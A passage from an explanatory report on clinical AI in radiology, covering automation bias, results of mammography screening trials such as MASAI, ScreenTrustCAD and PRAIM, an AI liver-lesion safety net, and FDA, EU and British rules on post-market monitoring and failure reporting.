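A hospital that saves radiologists' first readings can use them to test whether any of these remedies works. Once it knows the diagnoses, it can sort the cases as follows.

| First reading | AI's result | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The radiologist gave up a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The radiologist resisted an AI error |
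| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI's result led to a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The radiologist rejected useful help |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The AI repeated the radiologist's mistake |

The problems in the first and fourth rows need opposite remedies. If radiologists often give up correct answers, the hospital might require a second opinion before they change an answer. If they often reject useful help from the AI, the hospital might show them their past disagreements with it and the eventual diagnoses.

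*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes using the override rate, the share of AI results that clinicians overturn, as a safety indicator, and notes that nobody has validated it. The rate can be misleading on its own because two radiologists with the same rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose each overturns 40 of 1,000 results from an AI that is wrong 100 times. If the first corrects 35 errors and overturns 5 correct results, the number of errors falls to 70. If the second corrects 10 errors and overturns 30 correct results, it rises to 120.

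Logging may also change how radiologists behave. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. But logging might encourage radiologists to rush the first reading if they know that the AI's result will follow and that only the final decision affects the patient.

The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. A hospital needs roughly 100 AI errors with known diagnoses to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that radiologists accept. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, that takes about 1,000 scans. Studying missed cancers in a screening programme takes far more. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of the cancers, collecting enough misses would take about 160,000 exams, and each radiologist would have read only some of them.

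Hospitals that use the same product could pool their logs, but testing on a set of past cases would produce results much sooner. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, as recommending that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its patients. Radiologists could read part of the same set with the AI's results displayed, particularly after a software update, because the AI may then make different mistakes from the ones they have learned to expect.

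## Missed diagnoses in trials and routine use

Reader experiments use old scans, and no patient's care depends on the answers. Trials and studies of routine use can show whether AI and clinicians working together miss fewer diagnoses, but only if researchers follow up patients who got a negative result.

Many breast screening clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, before large studies had checked whether it made screening more accurate. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Fenton and colleagues in which detection of in situ (non-invasive) cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced CAD, though this could have been chance. Detection of invasive cancers didn't rise. CAD also produced more false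 positives and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

Finding more cancers is therefore not enough to show that software prevents harmful misses. The interval cancer rate is a better test, because it counts cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result.

### How MASAI used the AI's score

The Swedish MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had ordinary double reading without AI. For the other half, the commercial AI product Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

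| AI's score | Readers | What the readers got from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks |
| Highest 1% of exams | Two | The score, marks and an "extra high risk" flag |
| No score, because the software failed | Two | Nothing |

The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman with an extra-high-risk flag unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read exams alone.

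The readers looked at each mammogram before turning on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. Lång and colleagues chose this deliberately, hoping that a low score would make readers less likely to recall healthy women and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. In effect, they were trying to benefit from automation bias. The risk is that a cancer with a low score also gets less attention, and from only one reader.

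### Cancers found and cancers missed in MASAI

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, and NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* gives the number in each group.

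| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | |
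| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and the 83 extra recalls included 76 extra cancers. Because the trial was randomized, differences between the groups of women are unlikely to explain these results.

The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening wasn't much worse. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The results are compatible with anything from about six fewer interval cancers to about three more per 10,000 women screened.

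The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls MASAI's 12% reduction in interval cancers nonsignificant, but Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) says that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction". A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. That is more than ten times as many as in MASAI and well above the 700,000 in Britain's EDITH trial.

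The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it measures missed cancers only indirectly. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, which count whether or not they would have caused symptoms before the next exam.

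AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but there were only about two fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 12 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, so those women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The AI group may also have included more women with cancer by chance, although chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

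The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The extra in situ cancers included 21 ductal carcinomas, of which 12 were high-grade, nine were intermediate and none were low-grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous. This pattern is better than the one Fenton found with the older software. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but both differences could be due to chance.

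These results may not carry over to every hospital. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI product and one model of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The recall rate was also unusually low. The Scottish service described earlier recalled 5.0% of women without AI, more than twice MASAI's rate, so its readers might respond to the scores differently.

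### What radiologists did with the strongest warnings

MASAI's first 80,000 women provide more detail about how readers used the scores. Among the 39,996 women in the AI group at that stage, the radiologists found these cancers:

| Score | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The extra-high-risk group, which is part of the last row, contained 490 exams. The radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised recalls in the AI group by 35%. The recall rate among flagged women was similarly low in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues take the low rate as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision.

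The trial is good evidence that radiologists prevented many unnecessary recalls. It doesn't show that their review prevented missed cancers, because rejecting a flag can lower the number of cancers found at screening but never raise it. The 301 women would need follow-up to show how many of the rejected flags were right. The trial also had no group in which the AI's strongest flags led straight to recall, so it can't measure the overall effect of the radiologists' review.

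Among exams with low scores (1 to 7), readers found only one cancer per 5,000. Either there were few cancers to find, or the low scores led readers to overlook some. The interval cancer result is evidence against a large number of extra misses, which should have increased interval cancers unless the AI prevented a similar number of misses elsewhere.

### Replacing one of two radiologists

MASAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what each reader contributed. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, researchers could compare the readers on the same mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI product from Lunit independently read each of 55,581 exams. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it and decided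 whether to recall the woman. For each combination of readers, the researchers then counted the cancers that it would have flagged for discussion and that the hospital later diagnosed.

| Readers before the discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI missed 23 of the 269 cancers. The first radiologist flagged 15 of those, and only the second radiologist flagged the other eight. If AI replaced the second radiologist, the pair would therefore miss those eight cancers but catch the 19 that neither radiologist had flagged, a net gain of 11. This is direct evidence that a radiologist and the AI each miss some cancers that the other catches, although their misses may still overlap more than they would by chance.

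Under the "AI alone" strategy, two radiologists still discussed every exam the AI flagged. Across all three readers, 6,002 exams went to discussion, and the radiologists recalled 1,716 of the women. Removing readers from the first stage doesn't remove the need for these discussions and may increase it. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports later results from Dembrower's team, in which AI fully replaced one radiologist. The team found more cancers and recalled fewer women but held more discussions.

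AI may also have influenced the double-reading results, because the radiologists could see its score and marks for every exam during their discussions, including exams that only a radiologist had flagged. A low score might have led them to dismiss a cancer they would have caught in a discussion without AI. The table would then understate what two radiologists can do by themselves. If an AI mark helped them catch a cancer, the table would overstate it.

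In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their exam than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the radiologists may have been stricter with AI-flagged exams and recalled only the women whose mammograms looked most suspicious.

ScreenTrustCAD also counted only cancers that the hospital diagnosed within three months. It therefore can't show how many cancers all three readers missed or how many the discussion wrongly dismissed. The results don't apply to women with breast implants, 2,763 of whom the researchers excluded because nobody had validated the software for that group. In routine screening, an intended-use filter would have to enforce this kind of limit.

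### A warning after the radiologist calls an exam normal

PRAIM, a German study, comes closest to testing an alert in routine care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to read each exam in ordinary software or in an AI-supported viewer made by Vara. Vara was also behind the decision referral study described earlier, and some of PRAIM's researchers worked for the company.

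As in that study, a "safety net" alert appears if a radiologist calls one of the most suspicious exams normal. Only then does the radiologist see the AI's marks, and they have to accept or reject the suggestion. The viewer also labels the least suspicious exams as normal in the worklist. In the AI group, which included every exam that at least one radiologist read in Vara's viewer, the safety net worked as follows:

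| Stage | Exams |
|---|---|
| AI's score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the exam normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield for a second look. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Two radiologists read each exam, and one suspicious reading was enough to send it to a consensus conference, so the second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. Radiologists may also read a little less carefully if they expect to be alerted when they miss something.

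Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women in those cases may also have had cancer, and the researchers plan to check using two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM also provides weak evidence of harm from the "normal" label. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams that the AI had labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Vara's software also scored the control group's exams, without showing the result in the ordinary viewer. Radiologists in that group found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams with a normal result, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

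The missing 16 cancers could reflect automation bias. But the numbers are small, and a radiologist who noticed something suspicious could switch to the ordinary viewer, which would move the cancer into the control group. In both groups, radiologists also sent about 5% of these exams to a consensus conference, so those in the AI group hadn't stopped looking. Even if the harm is real, the benefit would be much larger if just half of the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected.

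### How much of PRAIM's gain depends on adjustment

AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These figures come from a statistical model, and the unadjusted figures are quite different.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
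| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the exams labelled normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. The new analysis accounts for the AI's label and for which radiologists read each exam, and it gives the most weight to radiologists who regularly contributed to both groups.

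This is a sensible correction, and the result held up in several alternative analyses. In one, the researchers replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect, and the model estimated an effect of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias of several percentage points. More than half of the reported gain in detection, and all of the small drop in recall, depends on getting the adjustment right.

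The extra cancers in this study also resemble Fenton's results more than MASAI's extra cancers do. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, which tend to be the most aggressive, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. The study made many such comparisons, so this fall may also be due to chance. Still, if AI were preventing the most dangerous misses, one would hope to see a rise. Interval cancers will be a better test once the follow-up is complete.

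### Haemorrhages and chest X-rays

Missed cancers are easier to find in mammography than in most of radiology, because screening programmes invite the same people back and can link their records to a cancer registry. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomized trials.

For haemorrhage detection on head CT, the worklist studies described earlier mainly measured time. Reading a scan sooner could help a patient only if the radiologist finds the bleed. To count missed bleeds, a hospital would have to follow up patients with negative reports, for example by checking whether they return with a haemorrhage that is visible on the first scan.

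The chest X-ray studies described earlier leave a similar gap. In the year-long British test, clinicians never saw the AI's results, so the test measured only how the software performed alone. At Northwestern, radiologists used the AI's drafts in patient care, but later corrections and peer review can't give a reliable count of missed diagnoses.

### Checking CT scans for overlooked liver lesions

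An AI can also check for missed findings after a radiologist has written the report. It compares its own result with the report and raises an alert only if it finds something the report doesn't mention. The radiologist's original conclusion is already on record, so the hospital can see what the alert changed.

A recent example is the Liver Diagnosis Network (LiON), which detects liver lesions using contrast-enhanced CT and clinical data. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) describes the *Nature Medicine* study of LiON. The developers trained it on 6,443 patients and tested it on past scans from 22,251 others, where its AUROC was 97.5%. They then used it as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care, where its AUROC was 95.2%.

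The radiologists and LiON together identified 51 lesions that had been overlooked, 15 of them malignant. Hospitals amended 37 reports, and 22 cases led to a specialist team review and a change in treatment. The amendments imply that at least some alerts came after a radiologist had finished the report.

One overlooked cancer per 689 patients matters because CT often decides whether a patient is investigated further. The changes in treatment also make this stronger evidence than a count of correct marks. But a single-arm trial has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 15 cancers the patients' other doctors would soon have found anyway, or whether those patients lived longer as a result. As in PRAIM, some radiologists may have read less carefully because they knew software would check their work.

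The number of false alarms also matters, and AUROC doesn't measure it. Suppose a checker wrongly finds a lesion in 5% of patients whose report correctly says that the liver is normal. For 10,000 such patients, it would send 500 reports back to radiologists. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 17 hours, which most departments could probably manage if the checker also found around 15 cancers. A larger problem is that radiologists who see more than 30 false alarms for every cancer may start dismissing alerts quickly. Yesil notes that the trial couldn't measure how false alarms would affect radiologists' stress or fatigue over time.

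### Which part of the workflow caused the benefit

A hospital deciding what to buy or keep would want to know which part of these workflows helped, but the study designs can only partly show this.

| Study | What differed | What the design can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The whole reading procedure, assigned at random | The effects of scores, marks, recall instructions and fewer readers |
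| ScreenTrustCAD | Which readers could send an exam to discussion, for the same women | The effect of the discussion itself, or of showing AI results during it |
| PRAIM | Whether at least one radiologist chose the AI viewer | The effects of the normal label, the safety net and the radiologists' choice of viewer |
| LiON trial | The report before and after the alert, for the same patient | Cancers that other doctors would have found, and any change in how carefully radiologists read |

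Using one reader instead of two is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found in MASAI, since a second reader normally finds more. The marks probably helped, and the scores may have helped too by showing radiologists which exams deserved the most attention. The instruction to recall extra-high-risk women might also have made radiologists less willing to dismiss a subtle finding. A hospital that bought the same software but hid the scores or dropped the instruction might not get the same result.

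None of these studies tested whether it is safer to have a clinician approve results. Radiologists made the final decision in every group, so any benefit from their approval applied to all of them.

The contribution of monitoring is also unknown, because neither MASAI nor PRAIM compared sites that had it with sites that didn't. Staff in MASAI tracked the overall recall rate to make sure it didn't fall below the 2.1% average of the six months before the trial, since a fall could have meant that readers were missing cancers. In PRAIM, Vara monitored the AI's predictions live. Monitoring might have been very useful, or there might have been no problems for it to catch. MASAI in particular used one version of the AI and one model of machine, so there was less opportunity for drift than in a typical hospital over several years.

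As another safeguard in MASAI, two radiologists read every exam that the AI failed to score. There were 342 of these exams, and at the control group's detection rate, screening would have found cancer in about two of the women. Double reading of unscored exams is a sensible precaution for any hospital, but two cancers are far too few to have affected the trial's results.

Two other studies randomized a narrower part of the process. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, which invited women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI or no MRI. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer, defined to include all interval cancers, over 27 months. Because every woman in the trial had a high score, a difference between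 the groups would show the benefit of giving such women an MRI, but not whether the AI selects women better than another method.

The other is the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, who randomly varied whether second readers knew that an opinion came from AI. This isolates the effect of disclosure on readers' corrections, but the experiment used old mammograms and couldn't affect anyone's care.

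A hospital could test an alert in a similar way by having the software randomly hide half of the alerts that it would show to radiologists who have called an exam normal. In PRAIM, about 9% of such alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If the second radiologist would have found cancer in 4% of these exams without an alert, a trial would need about 380 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PRAIM's AI group had nearly three times that many in total.

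Hiding a warning about a possible cancer is hard to justify, though. The hospital could instead delay every alert until both radiologists have recorded their decisions. No woman would lose the benefit of the alert, and the hospital could count the cancers that both radiologists had missed. This still wouldn't show whether radiologists read less carefully when they know an alert is coming. To test that, the hospital could randomly assign reading sessions to have alerts or not, tell the radiologists which kind each session is, and compare the decisions they make before any alert appears. For sessions without alerts, the software could run afterward so that someone still reviews the exams it flags.

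## Legal duties and the reporting of failures

Hospitals can decide whether to run such tests. Medical device law requires less, and most of it applies to manufacturers. In the United States, the European Union and Great Britain, manufacturers must track problems with their products after sale and report the serious ones. There is much less law on what a hospital must measure or how carefully a radiologist must read images.

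### How FDA clearance fixes the clinician's role

The FDA's definition of each type of product includes a role for the clinician. The same rules, in the eCFR, set out what the manufacturer has to show before it can sell the software.

| Type of software | What the clinician does | Main evidence of benefit before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reads every case under the ordinary standard of care | Triage works, for example by shortening the time to review |
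| Detection | Interprets the images, with marks to direct attention | Readers do better with the software |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care | Readers do better with the software |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Reviews the case completely, including the patient's history | Readers with the same training and experience as the intended users do better |

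These definitions limit what a manufacturer can sell and for what purpose. In the United States, state medical boards and malpractice law govern how doctors practise, so a radiologist who signs a report after a three-second look hasn't broken an FDA device rule, even though the FDA cleared the device on the assumption of a full review.

The specific conditions for these four types cover design, testing and labelling, but none requires the manufacturer to measure the software's accuracy in hospitals after clearance. General rules for medical devices fill some of this gap by requiring manufacturers to investigate complaints, report serious events and tell the FDA about many corrections and recalls. Manufacturers also need a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

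The exception to that last rule is the predetermined change control plan described earlier, in which the manufacturer also states how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release the planned updates without another review. Under the June 2026 classification for measurement software, the manufacturer must also assess the risks of the planned changes in advance and give users a version history and a summary of current performance.

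The lung nodule update described earlier changed the recommended follow-up for many patients, a change that a test of average measurement error might not reveal. A change control plan covers only the manufacturer's tests, so hospitals still need to compare versions themselves.

### The FDA's view of radiologists as a safeguard

In April 2026, the FDA rejected the idea that radiologists can be relied on to notice when a device has gotten worse. It was responding to a petition for Harrison.ai to exempt all four types of software from premarket review under certain conditions. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency received more than 45 comments. Most of them opposed the petition, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

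The petition argued that radiologists readily detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA answered that nobody may know the true diagnosis until the software has contributed to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell whether a mark is correct without a biopsy.

The FDA also doubted that a company's experience with one product guarantees the quality of its next. According to Carey, the agency's evidence was that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. This is a good argument for keeping premarket review, but the review can't detect what happens after a hospital upgrades its scanners.

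In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how the software will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked how people detect drift, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how to balance expert review against automated monitoring. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

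That request seems to have produced no guidance so far. The closest follow-up is a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) issued on 18 August, and it covers only generative AI, which in radiology mostly means software that drafts reports. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes three forms of monitoring that the discussion paper suggests: repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance.

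FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be a notable step, because the agency had cited the limits of postmarket monitoring when it refused the petition four months earlier. Lenz, who works at a law firm, writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. The paper states that it proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the powers it would need.

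### European duties that start in August 2028

The European Union's AI Act goes further than American law by giving duties to hospitals as well as manufacturers. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), and disregard or reverse the system's output.

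Article 26 covers the organisations that use the system. A hospital would have to:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system works, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell the manufacturer and the authorities about serious incidents.

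Article 14 is easier to satisfy formally than in practice. A manufacturer can warn users about automation bias and provide a button to reject each result. But the experiments described earlier suggest that warnings alone have little effect, and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions could already have rejected them. The Act doesn't set a minimum reading time or require a clinician to look at the scan before seeing the AI's result. It requires two people to verify a result in some uses of biometric identification, but not in medicine.

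The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, delayed these duties by a year for most imaging AI, to 2 August 2028. That date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. Software in this group is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, which is the case for nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. For a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

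The first list, however, covers systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare, which could arguably include software that reorders emergency head CTs. A manufacturer of such software would be wise to get legal advice before assuming it has until August 2028.

Most of these duties may also not apply to imaging devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to them directly. The EU could then add similar requirements to its medical device rules, but they wouldn't have to be identical. Even without that change, a product on sale before the deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if the manufacturer significantly changes its design afterwards. A hospital in 2029 could therefore be using an old product and a new one that carry different legal duties.

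The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance plan and collect data on its product throughout the product's life. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report, every year for higher-risk products and at least every two years for the rest. The manufacturer must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This last duty comes closest to monitoring for drift, but it relies on hospitals telling the manufacturer about incidents.

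### British duties for manufacturers and hospitals

Great Britain tightened its surveillance rules for manufacturers with regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025. (The Royal College of Radiologists gives the date as 1 October 2024, when separate changes to the ionising-radiation rules began.) Manufacturers must run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk. This includes monitoring the device's performance and analysing feedback throughout its lifetime.

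The clearest new duty for hospitals is to keep the software inventory described earlier, which excludes products that read only MRI or ultrasound. The ionising-radiation rules also require employers to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure, such as an X-ray, but this record does not show how carefully the person looked at an AI result.

An inventory won't detect a fall in accuracy either. The RCR treats local monitoring as the department's responsibility under clinical governance, the NHS's general system for managing quality and safety. An NHS standard on health IT safety requires hospitals to manage the clinical risks of software they deploy. The RCR also advises departments to ask each supplier for its surveillance plan or a summary.

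Responsibility can become unclear when a hospital buys several AI products through one platform. The platform company may hold the usage logs and records of failed analyses, while each AI's developer holds the accuracy data. If a scan never reaches the AI, each company may assume the other is counting such failures. The RCR's checklist therefore includes the question of who produces surveillance data when there are several vendors.

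### Accreditation and registries

Professional bodies are trying to fill the gaps with voluntary schemes. The American College of Radiology (ACR) accredits imaging departments, and Fang and colleagues report that it has begun developing accreditation for radiology AI. In comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the ACR told the FDA that accreditation could provide safeguards beyond the oversight of manufacturers and devices. An accreditor can ask about things that device clearance doesn't cover, such as who investigates an alarm and whether the hospital checks the AI after a scanner upgrade.

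Fang and colleagues want real-time monitoring to be part of accreditation. They also suggest that governments consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, since hospitals differ in their resources and vendors hesitate to reveal how their products work. They developed such a monitor, so they aren't neutral, but the argument is strong for small hospitals, which are the least able to build their own. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract the hospitals that already monitor well.

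The ACR also runs a registry called Assess-AI. Participating sites send it the AI's results, details of the exam and the findings in the radiologist's report, and can compare their figures with those of other sites. The comparison can show whether a problem is local, which a hospital can't tell from its own figures. If agreement between a haemorrhage detector and the radiologists falls at every site in the same week, the likely cause is a software update, while a fall at only one site suggests a local cause, such as a new scanner.

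Pooling also speeds up detection. A hospital with seven haemorrhages a month needs 10 months to collect the 70 cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Ten such hospitals together need one month, if the fall affects all of them. But a registry that uses radiologists' reports as the right answer has the same incorporation bias as a local audit.

The RCR's registry lists the AI products that departments report having deployed, so that others can find hospitals with the same product and share audit results. It doesn't measure accuracy.

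### Who has to report a failure

The legal duty to report begins when somebody connects an event with the device.

| Place | Who reports | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days |
| United States | Hospital | Deaths (to the FDA and the manufacturer) and serious injuries (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |
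| EU and Great Britain | Manufacturer | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

Shorter deadlines apply in the most urgent cases. The FDA lets manufacturers of some devices group similar malfunctions into summary reports, but its *Product Classification* entry lists triage software as ineligible. Manufacturers must therefore file a separate report for each reportable malfunction of a haemorrhage alert.

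EU law encourages hospitals to report incidents but lets national governments set most of their legal duties. In Britain, the RCR tells departments to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, rather than rely on the vendor to do so. Its broad definition of an adverse incident includes events that affected, or almost affected, a patient's diagnosis, such as a missed haemorrhage.

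### What recalls and adverse-event reports show

Few AI devices have any public record of failure. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They searched the FDA's adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no entries for 826 devices (91%).

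Manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826 devices, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study, so the absence of reports doesn't mean that the devices worked well. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Still, if the reporting system worked as an early warning, one would expect it to contain reports about most products that were later recalled.

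Three studies have counted device recalls across all of medicine, and their totals differ because they cover different devices and match records differently.

| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Separate recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
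| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not reported |

Ren's study included 692 radiology devices, of which 30 (4.3%) were recalled. But many "AI devices" are machines with built-in software, and the reported problems include faulty electrics and overheating. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, the group that includes most products discussed here. The published breakdown doesn't give a recall rate for standalone radiology software.

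The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 of them. Another 11 had software problems and 10 had problems with their output, such as wrong results, though one device can appear in several groups. The codes for these problems come from reports about each device, not from the recall itself, and the analysis doesn't check which came first, so the data don't quite show what Ren and colleagues conclude, that problems of use most often triggered recalls. A European safety notice may announce the same repair as an American recall.

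*Early Recalls* found that 109 of the 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Manufacturers began 79 (43%) of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for other devices cleared by the same route. Faults that appear so early were probably present from the start, which suggests that better testing before sale could have caught some of them. Ren's figures support this, since manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, however, the estimated risks of recall in the first year differed little (4.9% against 3.7%), with wide uncertainty.

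Slow drift is unlikely to appear in recall data. After the Scottish mammography upgrade, the remedy was to adjust the AI's threshold for that site, and a manufacturer could do the same at one hospital after another without recalling the product.

Adverse-event reports are just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found 489 reports for 36 devices, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A review, *From model failure to system harm*, cites a separate analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, where 16% of reports described harm and 4% described near misses. If people reported both, near misses should appear much more often than harm, so most near misses probably go unreported. The review concludes that these reports can't reliably show how often AI harms patients, because nobody knows how many events went unreported or how many patients the devices were used on.

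### Why a signed miss rarely becomes a device report

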